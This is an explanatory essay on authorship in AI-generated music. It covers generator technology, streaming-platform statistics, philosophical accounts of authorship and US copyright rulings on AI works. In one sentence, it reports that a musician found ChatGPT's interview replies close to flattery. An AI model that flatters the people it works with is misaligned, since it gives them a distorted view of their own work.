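# Authorship and Attribution in AI-Generated Music: Is the Author Diluted, and What Happens to Listeners' Trust?

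## How AI music is made, and why it raises a question about authors

AI-generated music is music whose sound comes wholly or partly from a generative system, a program that developers train on existing recordings to produce new audio on request. The best-known systems are Suno, which a start-up in Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened to the public in December 2023, and Udio, which former Google DeepMind researchers released in April 2024. A user with no musical training can type a sentence into either one and get back a finished song, with or without vocals.

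Computers helped compose music long before today's AI systems. In 1957 Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson programmed the ILLIAC I to produce the *Illiac Suite* for string quartet. Programs of that period followed rules and templates that people had written, so listeners could name those people as the makers of the piece. Newer systems learn musical patterns from other people's recordings, which makes it harder to say who the author is. An author is the person or group whom others can properly name as the maker of a work, though philosophers and lawyers have different tests for this. Credit is the public statement of who contributed what to a song, and it can be wrong about the author.

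### From recordings to a new song

Developers of a text-to-music system start with a large collection of recordings, paired with words that describe their genre, instruments, mood and perhaps lyrics. They train a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers) to reconstruct or continue this audio. After each attempt, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers so that the next attempt is slightly closer to the original. The trained model consists of these numbers rather than stored recordings, although models of this kind can sometimes reproduce stretches of their training data.

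Suno does not disclose which recordings it uses, and Udio did not disclose its method at launch, but other developers have described theirs. Riffusion, which Seth Forsgren and Hayk Martiros released in December 2022, is the easiest to follow because it works with pictures. A spectrogram is an image of sound, with time running from left to right, pitch from bottom to top, and brightness showing loudness. Forsgren and Martiros further trained an existing image generator, Stable Diffusion, on spectrograms. Generators of this type start from random noise and remove it step by step, steering towards an image that fits the text. Given the text "bossa nova with electric guitar", Riffusion produces the spectrogram of a few seconds of music that nobody played, and a standard calculation, the inverse Fourier transform, turns the image into audio. Google's MusicLM, from January 2023, instead represents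 audio as a string of short coded units and predicts them one after another, much as a chatbot predicts the next word.

A prompt is the text a user gives the system, and the prompter is the person who instructs the system and chooses among its outputs. A prompt can name a genre, supply lyrics, outline a story or point to artists whose sound the user wants. Suno also accepts audio, such as a hummed tune. The first version of Udio returned two songs per prompt, each about 30 seconds long, which users could extend. Paying users were later able to regenerate one passage and keep the rest. Because generation involves randomness, the same prompt usually produces a different song each time. Prompters who care about the result therefore spend much of their time listening to songs, rejecting them and trying again, while others can upload the first one they get.

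### Who has a hand in a generated song

In April 2024 a Suno user put in the text of the MIT License, a few paragraphs of legal boilerplate that programmers attach to free software, and got a sentimental piano ballad. The words came from whoever drafted the licence, who had no song in mind. The user had the idea of setting them. The tune, the voice and the piano came out of the system. Behind a song like this, once it reaches a streaming service, stand quite a few people:

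- The musicians whose recordings went into the training data. Some of them may be dead, as Detweiler, Coleman and colleagues (2022), in *Redefining Relationships in Music*, point out, and it is difficult to know which of them influenced a given song.
- The developers, who chose the data, designed the model and set its limits, such as filters against copying known songs.
- The prompter.
- Anyone who works on the song by hand: a lyricist, a producer who rearranges the parts, a singer who replaces the synthetic voice.
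- The distributor, a company that delivers tracks to streaming services for artists and labels, and that passes on the names the uploader provides.
- The streaming service, which decides whether to carry the track, recommend it, label it or pay for it.

An ordinary record also has many contributors, but people don't find its authorship puzzling, since somebody decided how the tune goes. By contrast, the musicians in the training data never heard of the ballad, the developers set up a process without knowing what it would produce, and the user may have chosen a finished melody from a handful of candidates but did not write it. Each has some claim to have made the song, but each claim lacks something a songwriter's would have.

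### Compositions, recordings and degrees of AI use

Musicians distinguish between a composition and a recording, though a listener hears them as one. A composition is the melody, harmony, words and structure of a song, which people can perform. A recording is one fixed set of sounds. When a second singer covers a song, there are two recordings of one composition, and the songwriter may not perform on either.

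Suno and Udio generate a recording without needing a score first, and the composition is whatever a musician could work out from the audio. A songwriter can also write the melody and words and have a system generate the performance, which gives a human composition in a generated recording. If a band learns a song generated by Suno and plays it in a studio, only the recording is human. Tidal's *AI Policy* covers only recordings and rules out action over AI-generated compositions, so the streaming service would not act against the band's version. Houghton (2026), in *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks*, reports that Tidal kept this distinction when it announced a ban on wholly generated recordings in November. Apple Music has separate tags for the recording, composition, artwork and video, according to Alston (2026), in *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated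 Tracks*.

Tracks also vary in how much AI went into them. In wholly generated music, a generative system produces all the audio, usually from a text prompt. In AI-assisted music, people do the main creative work and a system supplies some parts. There are many degrees between the two, and different bodies draw the line in different places. In July 2026, a coalition that included IFPI and the RIAA, the trade bodies for record companies worldwide and in the United States, proposed two categories. According to Alston, a recording counts as AI-assisted under the proposal only if people perform the lead vocals and the primary instruments. ARIA, the Australian recording industry's association, similarly classes a recording as "AI-generated" if it has an AI lead vocal.

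If someone writes a song, plays every instrument on it and uses a synthetic voice only for the singing, the track is AI-generated under ARIA's definition. Tidal acts only on wholly generated recordings and accepts that a track that is 99 percent AI may go unlabelled, partly because AI-assisted tracks are harder to detect. Deezer, a French streaming service, has the same difficulty, as its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters in an interview carried by Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026). The counts these services publish therefore cover only wholly generated music and omit however much assisted music is in circulation.

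### How much there is, and how much of it people hear

Even by that narrow definition, AI music has grown fast. Deezer (2025) reported receiving over 50,000 wholly generated tracks a day in November 2025, or 34 percent of everything delivered to it. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Music Is Already Here* gives figures of about 75,000 a day and 44 percent for April 2026. In July, Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) announced that the share had exceeded half at its June peak.

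Three services have released figures on both uploads and plays. Deezer's most recent upload figures are in a company notice of 13 October, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Tidal published its figures on 24 November, when it announced the ban, and both *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) and Houghton reported them. Oliver Schusser, the vice president in charge of Apple Music, gave its figures in an April interview with the trade magazine Billboard, which AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening* summarises.

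| Service | Wholly generated share of new tracks | Listening | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deezer | Over 50% on peak days; nearly 90,000 tracks a day (October 2026) | 1–3% of streams | Wendel |
| Tidal | 43% over 90 days (to late November 2026) | 96% of AI-tagged tracks had no plays in three months | Houghton |
| Apple Music | Over a third (April 2026) | Below 0.5% of usage | AppleInsider |

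All of these figures rest on the companies' own detection methods. TechRadar's *Every label in the world is delivering AI* quotes Schusser's wording, "what we would say is 100% AI". Still, three competitors using different tools found the same pattern, which makes it hard to dismiss. Tidal's worst day was 6 November, when over 60 percent of deliveries were wholly AI-generated. Its catalogue held about 27 million such tracks, 6.3 percent of the total, and 94 percent of them came from Suno.

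Deezer found that up to 85 percent of the streams on wholly AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone had manipulated the play counts, typically to collect royalties. The rate across its whole catalogue was 8 percent. If the 85 percent rate still holds, real plays of AI music make up between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of Deezer's streams, which is close to Apple's figure.

Deezer attributes the low share to its own policy of keeping these tracks out of recommendations and editorial playlists, so the share doesn't show what the public thinks of the music. Tidal's music lead, Robert Andersen, took the 96 percent of tracks that went unplayed as a sign that listeners would welcome the ban, but listeners never came across those tracks, so the figure doesn't show that they disliked them. The figure would also be more informative alongside the equivalent one for obscure human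 recordings, many of which go unplayed too.

Many people can also come across generated music even when it makes up a small share of total plays. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57 percent already had at least one wholly generated track in their playlists. In a survey that the polling firm Ipsos ran in eight countries for the same release, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. These are different groups of people, and a single track in a large library is enough to count, so the gap is only a rough measure of how many listeners are mistaken. But it suggests that many people have saved a song without knowing it was generated. A few generated songs have also found large audiences. "Walk My Walk", released under the name Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country download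 sales in November 2025, and the AI band The Velvet Sundown drew a million listeners on Spotify the same year.

### The claim that authorship is being diluted

Concern about how AI music affects authors and listeners predates Suno and Udio. In 2022, Detweiler and colleagues wrote about earlier tools. Some generated a complete audio file in a few clicks, while others let users change the code or supply their own recordings. They observed that AI was unsettling long-standing divisions of roles, such as a composer writing a score, a performer playing it and an audience listening. They suggested that such changes can alter relationships in music by "expanding the notion of authorship, potentially diluting it". The connection between creator and listener may weaken as a result, along with trust in a "shared intention of using this music for a shared societal purpose".

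That is the whole of the claim, a single hedged sentence in a short position paper. The paper grew out of a two-day workshop. Most of the participants worked at Google, which also supported the work with an unrestricted grant, and the authors acknowledge that their backgrounds are "relatively narrow". They ran no experiment and offered no test, so the sentence has the standing of a conjecture by well-informed people. It is useful all the same, because it joins three ideas that usually turn up separately. Taken apart, it has three links:

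1. Dilution: as more people and systems share in making music, being its author comes to mean less.
2. Connection: as authorship comes to mean less, the tie between the person who made the music and the person who hears it weakens.
3. Trust: as that tie weakens, listeners stop trusting that they and the maker want the same thing from the music.

Having many contributors does not by itself dilute authorship. Films have hundreds, and critics still speak of a director's work. If AI music does dilute authorship, the cause would have to be something about how generative systems take part, and the paper does not say what that is.

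The connection link has to account for the attachment many people feel to folk songs and lullabies of unknown origin. Detweiler and colleagues also mention a possible opposite effect. If more listeners try making music themselves, they may come to value skilled musicians more, as the researchers think happened when the video game *Guitar Hero* won new fans for the virtuosos it featured.

On trust, the paper never explains what a "shared societal purpose" is. A hymn or a protest song fairly clearly has one, since the singer and audience are there for the same reason. It is less clear that someone who plays a playlist while ironing shares any purpose with the people who recorded the music, and AI can't reduce trust of this kind where there was none.

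"Correspondingly" may mean that each loss causes the next, or only that all three result from the same change in how people make music. If each loss causes the next, evidence that authorship is not weakening would remove the paper's reason for expecting trust to fall. If all three result from the same change, listeners could lose trust even though nobody thinks any less of authors, for instance because they discovered that a singer they had followed for months did not exist.

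## What makes someone the author of a piece of music

Whether AI music dilutes authorship depends on what it takes to be an author. Philosophers of art mostly look at whether a person caused the work, whether they intentionally controlled the features that matter, and whether they are responsible for the result. Someone who writes a song at a piano does all of this at once, so listeners rarely have to decide which condition counts. With generated music they often do. It helps to have three imagined musicians to compare:

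- A types one line, "sad country song about a lost dog", and publishes the first result.
- B writes lyrics, generates eighty versions, selects one and edits it.
- C writes and sings a song, and has a system add strings.

### Causing the song

Under the simplest causal test, an author is anyone without whom the work would not exist. A passes, since there would be no song if A had not asked for one. But the people who built the system and those who invested in it also pass, so the test is far too broad.

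Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024), in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*, define a "creator" as anyone who contributes significantly to an output. They judge a contribution by how the output would have looked without it and whether someone else could easily have supplied it. They also discount indirect contributions. A friend who lends a painter a free studio makes the paintings possible without affecting how they look, and the developers of a generative system are usually in much the same position. The other factors they weigh are control, originality, time and effort, leadership and independence. Each is a matter of degree, and none is enough on its own to make someone a creator.

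Khosrowi and colleagues compare two people who make pictures with an image generator. Jake asks for a "cat on a mat" and picks one of the four results. Jill, an experienced artist, starts from a hand-drawn sketch and guides the system through many images until it matches the picture she had in mind. They conclude that the generator has a stronger claim than Jake to have created his cat picture, but that it is closer to a tool when Jill uses it.

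A is in Jake's position. If A had clicked a second later, A would have got and published a different song. C is more like Jill, except for the strings. B's case is mixed because the words would be entirely different without B, but the tune would differ only as far as B's choosing and editing changed it.

### Intentional control

A cat that walks across a piano produces a tune of sorts by accident, but nobody would call it a composer. Many accounts of authorship therefore require an intention, and Trogdon (2024) lays out the requirements of three of them in *Complete Artworks without Authors*.

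In the version that Trogdon draws from the philosopher Paisley Livingston, the author of a song must intend to make a song with certain artistically relevant properties, such as expressing an attitude or showing skill. The intention must also contribute to the making of the song in a way that makes the person who holds it "ultimately responsible" for the song, at least in part. A meets the first condition, because A wanted a sad song and sadness is artistically relevant. The second condition is harder to meet, because the song is sad because of its melody, its tempo and the catch in the singer's voice, none of which were determined by A's intention.

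A version based on work by Sondra Bacharach and Deborah Tollefsen instead requires an author to intend to make the work by some substantive procedure, which means having a plan that goes beyond the minimum needed to make that kind of thing. One could argue either way about whether A meets this requirement. Using a generator is a choice of procedure, since nobody has to use one to make a song, but it is also about the least a person can do to get a song. Trogdon has the same difficulty with the studio assembly lines that produced American comics in the 1940s, and leaves the question open.

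Christy Mag Uidhir's version is much stricter. Roughly, to be an author, someone must intend each of the properties that make the work a song, film, or comic. Trogdon points out that artists hardly ever have all of these intentions, so most works of art would have no author. That seems a good reason to set this version aside.

For B, the most useful account is the one that Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, proposes, because it looks at how a work develops over time. Cao argues that authorship depends on whether a person's reasons shape the work, and sets four conditions:

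1. The person's reasons can form and change during the work.
2. The person reflects on these reasons and takes them up.
3. The reasons make a real difference to where the work goes next.
4. The person can reject the direction the system takes by default and redirect it.

Cao also requires, at minimum, that the work be traceable to the person, but says that meeting all these requirements does not by itself establish authorship. Choosing the final version isn't enough either, because someone can enter many prompts, regenerate many times and pick one result while working mainly within the possibilities the system supplied.

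We therefore can't learn much about B from the number eighty. Suppose B plays all eighty versions and keeps the catchiest. Suppose instead that B notices in the twelfth version that a cheerful chorus makes the last verse sound sarcastic, and decides that sarcasm suits the song. B then rewrites the verse and rejects every later version with a sincere vocal. B clearly meets Cao's conditions only in the second case, even though B wrote lyrics and generated eighty versions in both.

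### Responsibility for the result

Hick (2014), in *Authorship, Co-Authorship, and Multiple Authorship*, bases authorship on power, responsibility and creation. Moruzzi, in *Big Tech is wrong*, also names responsibility, alongside agency and expression. But "responsibility" can mean responsibility for how a song goes, which a songwriter has, or for releasing it, which a publisher has. Trogdon notes that someone can be responsible for a work without endorsing it. A has done the reverse by endorsing a song without deciding how it goes.

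The difference affects who is to blame when something goes wrong. Khosrowi and colleagues imagine that Jake types an innocent prompt and gets back images full of racist stereotypes. They find it implausible to hold him responsible for them. If A's song came back with a slur in it and A published it anyway, A would deserve blame, but only as a careless publisher. B wrote the words, so a slur in them would be B's own. If C's strings turned out to copy a famous film theme, C would be responsible for releasing them, but not for composing them.

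Taking responsibility for a release also isn't enough to make someone an author, because it is too easy to do. A record label can promise to answer for everything it puts out, but that doesn't make it a songwriter.

| Test | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The song would not exist without them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They made a large difference to how it sounds | No | Words, yes; music, depends on the editing | Yes, except the strings |
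| They intended artistically relevant properties | Yes, in outline | Yes | Yes |
| Their reasons steered the work as it developed | No | Only if they changed course in response to what they heard | Yes |
| They are responsible for its features | Barely | Words, yes; music, in part | Yes, except the strings |
| They are responsible for releasing it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

C passes every test for being an author of the song. A passes only the tests that a patron would pass by hiring a songwriter to write a sad song, and nobody considers the patron the composer. The tests give seriously conflicting results only for B, who is certainly the author of the lyrics but may or may not be an author of the music.

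### Co-authors and mere contributors

One option is to say that B shares the authorship with others. According to Trogdon, Livingston holds that people co-author a work when they collectively intend to make it and this intention makes each of them partly responsible for it. Livingston takes the idea of a collective intention from Michael Bratman, for whom each member of the group must also have the intention individually. Bacharach and Tollefsen instead follow Margaret Gilbert, who requires only a joint commitment to act as one body. On Gilbert's account, a band could write a song together even if no member ever thought "I intend to write this song".

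On both views, someone can do a lot of work without becoming an author. Trogdon gives the example of a technician who helps an artist make a print. The technician forms many intentions, but they stand in for the artist's, and the artist is responsible for the print. Similarly, film editors do not normally count as authors of the films they edit. *Authorship, Aesthetics and the Artworld*, an article on joint authorship in copyright, proposes identifying the authors among many contributors by their role, authority and intention.

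Hick also distinguishes two kinds of shared work, in a passage that the website Circo del Herrero quotes. A work is multiply authored if it consists of separate parts attributable to different people, and co-authored if it is a unified whole without such parts. Hick's main example is the novel *Micro*, which Richard Preston finished after Michael Crichton's death. Hick finds it counterintuitive to deny that Crichton is a co-author. If Crichton is one, two people can perhaps share authorship without having worked together.

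That might seem to let in the musicians whose recordings trained B's system. But Crichton was writing that very novel, whereas the musicians were making other songs and had no part in B's plans. They fail every one of these accounts of co-authorship, however much their recordings contributed. (Whether they deserve credit or payment is a separate question.)

If the system isn't a co-author either, some of B's music may have no author. Trogdon argues that authorless works are possible, and offers the 1967 film *Casino Royale* as a likely case. It had seven directors and twelve screenwriters. The directors worked on separate episodes and were told not to talk to one another, and the producer said he lost control. Perhaps each director intended only to shoot the scenes in their contract, not to make a film.

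A closer parallel in music is Artificial.fm, an experimental radio station that uses OpenAI's music generator Jukebox. Gordon, Mahari and colleagues, who built the station, describe it in *Co-creation and ownership for AI radio* (2022). Local musicians supplied short openings for Jukebox to continue, and listeners rated the results on qualities such as how happy or danceable they were. The station is designed to use those ratings to choose the style of later songs. By July 2021, 40 people had given 522 ratings to 71 songs. Gordon and colleagues list five possible claimants to each song: the musician who supplied the opening, the musicians in the training data, the people who built the station, the listeners and the AI itself. They suggest dividing ownership among the contributors. But rating one song as danceable does not mean intending to make the next one, and it would be reasonable to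 conclude that these songs have several contributors but no author.

### Dice, chance and session players

We can check the tests against older music, because people have had time to settle who wrote it. In the early 1790s, soon after Mozart's death, publishers sold a musical dice game under his name, though he may not have devised it. The player rolls two dice for each of sixteen bars and looks up the total in a table of ready-made bars. The table allows up to 11^16, or about 46 quadrillion, waltzes, so a player is very likely to produce one that nobody has heard before. Still, nobody calls the player its composer. The composer is whoever wrote the bars to fit together. Producing a song that is new and would not otherwise exist therefore doesn't make A an author. The example doesn't show that Suno's developers are the authors either, since they didn't write any bars.

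John Cage's *Music of Changes* (1951) is a harder case. Cage tossed coins and consulted the *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese book of divination, to choose sounds, durations and loudness from charts he had drawn up. He wanted to keep his own taste out of the result, so he gave up control over many features that we expect an author to control. Yet everyone attributes the piece to Cage. Bacharach and Tollefsen's version explains this best, because Cage had a definite procedure in mind and worked hard to carry it out. A could make a similar claim only if the procedure were A's own and mattered to the piece, but A used the default settings of someone else's product.

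In the 1980s the composer David Cope began writing a program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence, that analysed scores by composers such as Bach and Chopin and recombined their patterns into new pieces. Cope picked the scores and chose which results to release. Anscomb (2022), in *Creating Art with AI*, describes the same two kinds of choice in visual art, where people select the images that go into a system and then sift what comes out. Cope is fairly easy to credit because he made both kinds of choice and also wrote the program. When people use Suno, the company makes the choices about training and the prompter makes the choices about output, so neither has as strong a claim to authorship as Cope.

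Sampling shows that someone can be very important to a piece without being its author. Producers have sampled a few seconds of Gregory Coleman's drumming on The Winstons' "Amen, Brother" (1969) in thousands of later tracks, many of which would sound completely different without him. But he and those producers never set out to make anything together.

Studio recording has close counterparts to both B and C. George Martin, the Beatles' producer, arranged the string quartet on "Yesterday" (1965), and Paul McCartney is still the song's author. His claim would be just as good if a system had written the quartet part. C is in that situation, which suggests that adding generated strings doesn't dilute C's authorship of the song.

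Pink Floyd's "The Great Gig in the Sky" (1973) is a less favorable comparison for B. The band paid a session singer, Clare Torry, a session fee to improvise without words over Richard Wright's chords. She later sued, and since a settlement in 2005 the credits have named her as a co-writer. Most people who hear the story think this is right, because she invented the melody she sang. The band gave her a loose instruction, listened to several takes and edited the best parts into the final vocal, which is very close to what B does. If this didn't give the band authorship of Torry's melody, it is hard to see how it gives B authorship of a melody generated by Suno.

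### An album made from junk mail

Bob Sturm, a music technology researcher at KTH in Stockholm, made the album *Music from the Spam Folder* by feeding his junk mail into Suno and Udio as lyrics. In *I made this (sort of)* (Sturm, 2025), he tries to work out in detail how much of the album's authorship is his. He argues that someone who writes a prompt is as much an author as "someone ordering food at a restaurant is a chef", however original the prompt is. He adds that anyone can copy a prompt to get music with a similar feel.

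Sturm considers a user who chooses among the outputs to be an editor, like someone compiling a mixtape. He doesn't count mixing as authorship, because it only changes the surface of a recording. Users do become authors when they perform a generated song or compose something new from it, and they can by remixing or sampling it, depending on how far they transform the material. By these standards, Sturm's share of the authorship varies a great deal from track to track. He left some recordings almost untouched, but assembled "Peace is the Way" from samples of 15 generated tracks, along with quotations from the rest of the album.

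Sturm also describes moments that he wishes he could take credit for. Halfway through one track, the narrator starts to recite a poem that wasn't in the prompt, then sings while an apparently live audience responds. In another project, a choir in Udio's setting of a tragic ballad suddenly becomes gentle on a line about a baby. This moved Sturm deeply, but he had done nothing to bring it about. He reports a "feeling of fraudulence" and attributes most of the album to the platforms. He suspects that anyone who followed his steps would get similar results, though he hasn't tested this. If he is right, his contribution to many of the tracks was what Khosrowi and colleagues would call redundant.

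Sturm's second album, *A Difficult Christmas*, came out of his failure to get Udio to produce the sound of a beginner practising the violin. Everything it generated sounded practised and polished, so in the end he played the violin himself, though he had never mastered it.

Sturm is one musician, so his account can't show how prompters generally feel. It also takes an odd form, since he had ChatGPT interview him and found some of its replies close to flattery. But he had good reason to claim more credit than he does, and he judges particular decisions on particular tracks, which makes his account more useful than a general verdict on prompting.

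### Selecting, instructing and trying again

Defenders of prompters have some good replies to the restaurant comparison, one of which is that selection is creative work. Photographers may take hundreds of pictures and show one, and Gordon and colleagues mention that the artist Mario Klingemann calls himself a "neurographer", a photographer of neural networks. The argument works better for photographers, though, because they framed all the shots they choose from. If B gave the same lyrics to eighty songwriters and recorded the setting B liked best, B would be the lyricist and would have shown good taste in choosing the tune, but the songwriter who wrote that setting would be the composer.

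How B selects matters more than how many versions there are. If B picks one of eighty finished songs, there are eighty possible results. If B builds the song from ten passages and picks each from eight candidates, the same eighty generations allow just over a billion (8^10) different songs, and B can base each choice on the earlier ones. That looks much more like composing. But the number of possible results isn't enough to establish authorship, since the player of the dice game has far more of them and no control over which one comes up.

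Another reply is that directors and conceptual artists also instruct others. Directors watch what the actors do and correct it, so they are closer to the B who changes course than to A. Conceptual artists are a better precedent for A. George Brecht's *Drip Music* (1962) is little more than an instruction to let water drip into a vessel, and whoever carries it out performs Brecht's piece. In the same way, the Suno user who had the MIT License set as a piano ballad is the author of a good joke, whoever or whatever produced the tune. But that works because people enjoy the idea itself, and few people would enjoy the idea of a sad song about a lost dog without the song.

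The strongest reply is that trying again gives a prompter real control. *On Vector Agency* describes the cycle of prompting, judging and revising as a continual negotiation between a person's intention and the system's output. Khosrowi and colleagues add that a user can have control without exercising it. If she gets exactly the right image on the first try, she still had control if she would have successfully corrected a wrong one. So if two people each publish the first song they get, one could have a much better claim to authorship than the other. But this depends on whether the correction would have worked, and in the case of Sturm's violin it didn't. Systems will improve at following instructions, which should strengthen the claims of prompters who know what they want, but not the claim of A, who would have accepted any output.

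The University of Cape Town's *Generative AI, Authorship, and the Dialectics of Imitation* (2026) discusses Mauricio Bustos, a Chilean producer known as FlowGPT, who used AI to make a song in the style of the singer Bad Bunny. Bustos argues that AI tools open up music to people without a label, expensive equipment or a good voice. This is a reason to let people use the tools, but it has little bearing on who the author is. As Cao points out, being able to produce more is different from having more say in how a work develops.

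### Whether the system could be the author

*From Tools to Authors* (Arielli, 2024) quotes Klingemann's remark that nobody who hears a piano asks whether the piano is the artist. But a music generator, unlike a piano, supplies the tune.

On a purely causal test, the system qualifies as an author. Its computations produce the sound directly, and if the prompter is as passive as A, they determine nearly everything about it. Khosrowi and colleagues therefore accept that a system can be a co-creator. They imagine that Jake asks a friend, Jana, for a picture of a cat, and she looks at some other cat pictures and sketches a few. Jana would get credit, they argue, so denying credit to a generator that contributes in a similar way assumes from the start that a system can't be a creator. However, they use "creator" to mean "maker" or "producer", and say that it needn't mean "artist", so a system could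 be a creator in this sense without being an author.

Tests based on intention are harder to meet. Anscomb examines AICAN, an image generator that the computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal and colleagues trained on 80,000 works of Western art. One of its two networks produces images and scores better when the other classifies them as art but can't assign them to a known style. In an experiment, people took AICAN's images for human work 75 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for a set of abstract expressionist paintings. Elgammal gives AICAN sole credit when he exhibits its images. Anscomb disagrees. She argues that creativity requires know-how and judgement directed at the task, and that AICAN has no beliefs or intentions to guide either. Its standard for a good image came from the researchers. She would still grant such systems some credit for the formal features of a work.

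Livingston's condition requires a system to intend a song with certain properties, and Cao's requires it to have reasons that it can revise as the work goes on. A system that planned an album, threw out weak takes and explained why would come much closer to meeting these conditions than AICAN does, and the dispute would then be about whether this behavior amounts to having intentions. The responsibility test requires that people could sensibly blame the system for a bad song or expect it to make amends, but at present they would blame the company or the prompter.

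*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) points out that several philosophers deny that AI systems can be authors but then offer them co-authorship, a role people also normally reserve for humans. The view that some outputs have no author avoids this tension, and it is the most plausible one for A's song, which A ordered and published but the system produced.

### Doing without the author

Some theorists doubt that identifying the author matters this much. In *The Death of the Author*, Barthes (1967) attacks critics who explain works through their makers' lives, for example by tracing Tchaikovsky's music to his "vice". He argues that a text is made of quotations from countless sources, and that a writer can only combine what others have already written. In his view, these quotations come together in the reader, and giving the text an author limits its meaning.

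This sounds like a description of a music generator, but AI does not prove Barthes right, because his argument is about interpretation. He denies that one can find out what a sentence means by identifying who is speaking in it. He has no doubt about who wrote his example, which he introduces as a sentence from a story by Balzac. A listener who agrees with Barthes can enjoy the songs of A, B and C without thinking about the people behind them, but that does not settle whose name belongs on each song.

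For Foucault (1969), in *What Is an Author?*, the name is what needs explaining. He treats the author as a function that a culture attaches to some texts and withholds from others: a private letter has a signatory but no author. He picks out four features of this "author-function":

- It depends on legal and institutional systems. Texts began to have authors, he argues, when the authorities wanted someone to punish, and ownership came later.
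- It varies between periods and kinds of text. People once accepted stories and epics without asking who wrote them, while medieval readers trusted a scientific text only if it carried a name.
- It takes work to construct. Saint Jerome, for instance, would remove a text from an author's list if it was worse than the others, contradicted them, differed in style or mentioned events after the author's death.
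- It doesn't refer simply to a real individual. The "I" of a novel is neither the writer nor quite the narrator.

Foucault admitted that he should have discussed music too, and his account fits it well. Concert audiences associate a symphony with its composer, while pop audiences usually associate a song with its singer, even if someone else wrote it. A prompter who released a hundred generated songs under one name, with the same voice and style and similar quality, could easily satisfy Jerome's criteria, and listeners would start to treat the name as an author's.

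Foucault describes how people assign authorship, but they can assign it wrongly. Torry deserved credit for her melody before the credits changed. Foucault's account still explains why a name can end up on a song that fails most of the philosophical tests. Distributors, courts and royalty systems all need someone to pay or hold liable, and A can fill that role.

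## Whom the law treats as the author

Authorship of a song matters in law mainly because the author is normally the first owner of the copyright, the right to stop others from copying, selling or performing the song. Copyright arises automatically once someone fixes an original work in a lasting form, such as a recording. In the United States, though, owners generally have to apply to the Copyright Office to register an American work before they can sue over it, so the Office has had to decide many of the early cases on AI.

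### The picture with a machine as its author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a system called the Creativity Machine and applied to register the copyright in a picture it produced, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named the machine as the author and said he had played no part in making the picture. The Copyright Office refused, and Thaler sued its director, Shira Perlmutter. He lost in federal district court in 2023 and in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia in 2025.

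The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", as Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* points out, so the appeals court worked out the meaning from the rest of the statute. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to the author's widow or widower, and transfers need a signature, none of which makes much sense for a machine. The court held that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being" (quoted in Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*, 2026).

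On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. It gave no reasons, according to *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026). The denial leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it, and Morgan Lewis note that the Court could still take up the human-authorship rule in another case.

Thaler's case has little bearing on most AI music, because he had disclaimed any role in creating the work. Almost everyone who uploads a generated song has at least typed a prompt, and it is harder to decide whether that makes them the author.

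### Why prompts alone are not enough in the United States

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors. The report is the main American answer to the question of authorship, and the Office wrote it after receiving more than 10,000 public comments.

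Copyright covers the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. Anyone may write a sad song about a lost dog, and each songwriter's copyright covers only their own words and notes. Someone who uses a machine can still be the author. In an 1884 Supreme Court case over a photograph of Oscar Wilde, the defendant argued that a photograph was merely the product of a machine. The Court held that the photographer was the author because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the scene, and those choices were visible in the picture.

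The Office then compared prompters with people who commission work. In one case, a charity hired an artist to make a sculpture, and an appeals court found that the charity's detailed suggestions were only ideas, which didn't make it an author. In another, a man who told a printer exactly how to rescale and relabel a set of maps was the author, because the printer only carried out his instructions mechanically. The Office thinks prompters are much closer to the charity, because they leave so many of the expressive choices to the generative system.

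To illustrate this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt was several lines long but didn't specify the cat's breed, size or pose, so the system supplied them. It also ignored a request for detailed wood and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office entered the same prompt again, it got a very different cat. For music, the Office cited a guide in which Udio warns users that "the same text describes an infinite number of possible audio tracks".

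That last argument proves less than it seems to. A written score also allows many different performances, yet the composer is the author of whatever the score fixes. Authorship of the tune depends on how much of it the prompt fixes, and "sad country song about a lost dog" fixes none of it.

Many users revise their prompts, but the Office gives two reasons why this doesn't make them authors. First, copyright depends on originality rather than effort, as the Supreme Court held in 1991 in a case about a telephone directory, so the hours spent revising are irrelevant. Second, entering a revised prompt is like "re-rolling" dice, because the user gets more results to choose from but no more control over how the system produces them.

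Some commenters argued that users become authors by adopting a result they like. They could draw on a 1951 case in which a court speculated that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the accidental line as his own. The Office disagreed, and quoted the law professor Daniel Gervais, who says that if he goes into a gallery looking for a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one that matches his idea, he hasn't painted it.

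The gallery comparison works well for somebody who picks one finished song. The dice comparison is weaker, because dice don't respond to what a player wants, whereas a prompter who finds a chorus too cheerful can ask for a darker one and will often get it. One group of publishers compared this to a painter who keeps dabbing at the canvas until it looks right. But the prompter usually controls mood, tempo or style this way, which copyright law treats largely as ideas, and the system still determines the notes. Steering a song like this can therefore matter a good deal to a philosophical account of authorship while giving very little support to a copyright claim.

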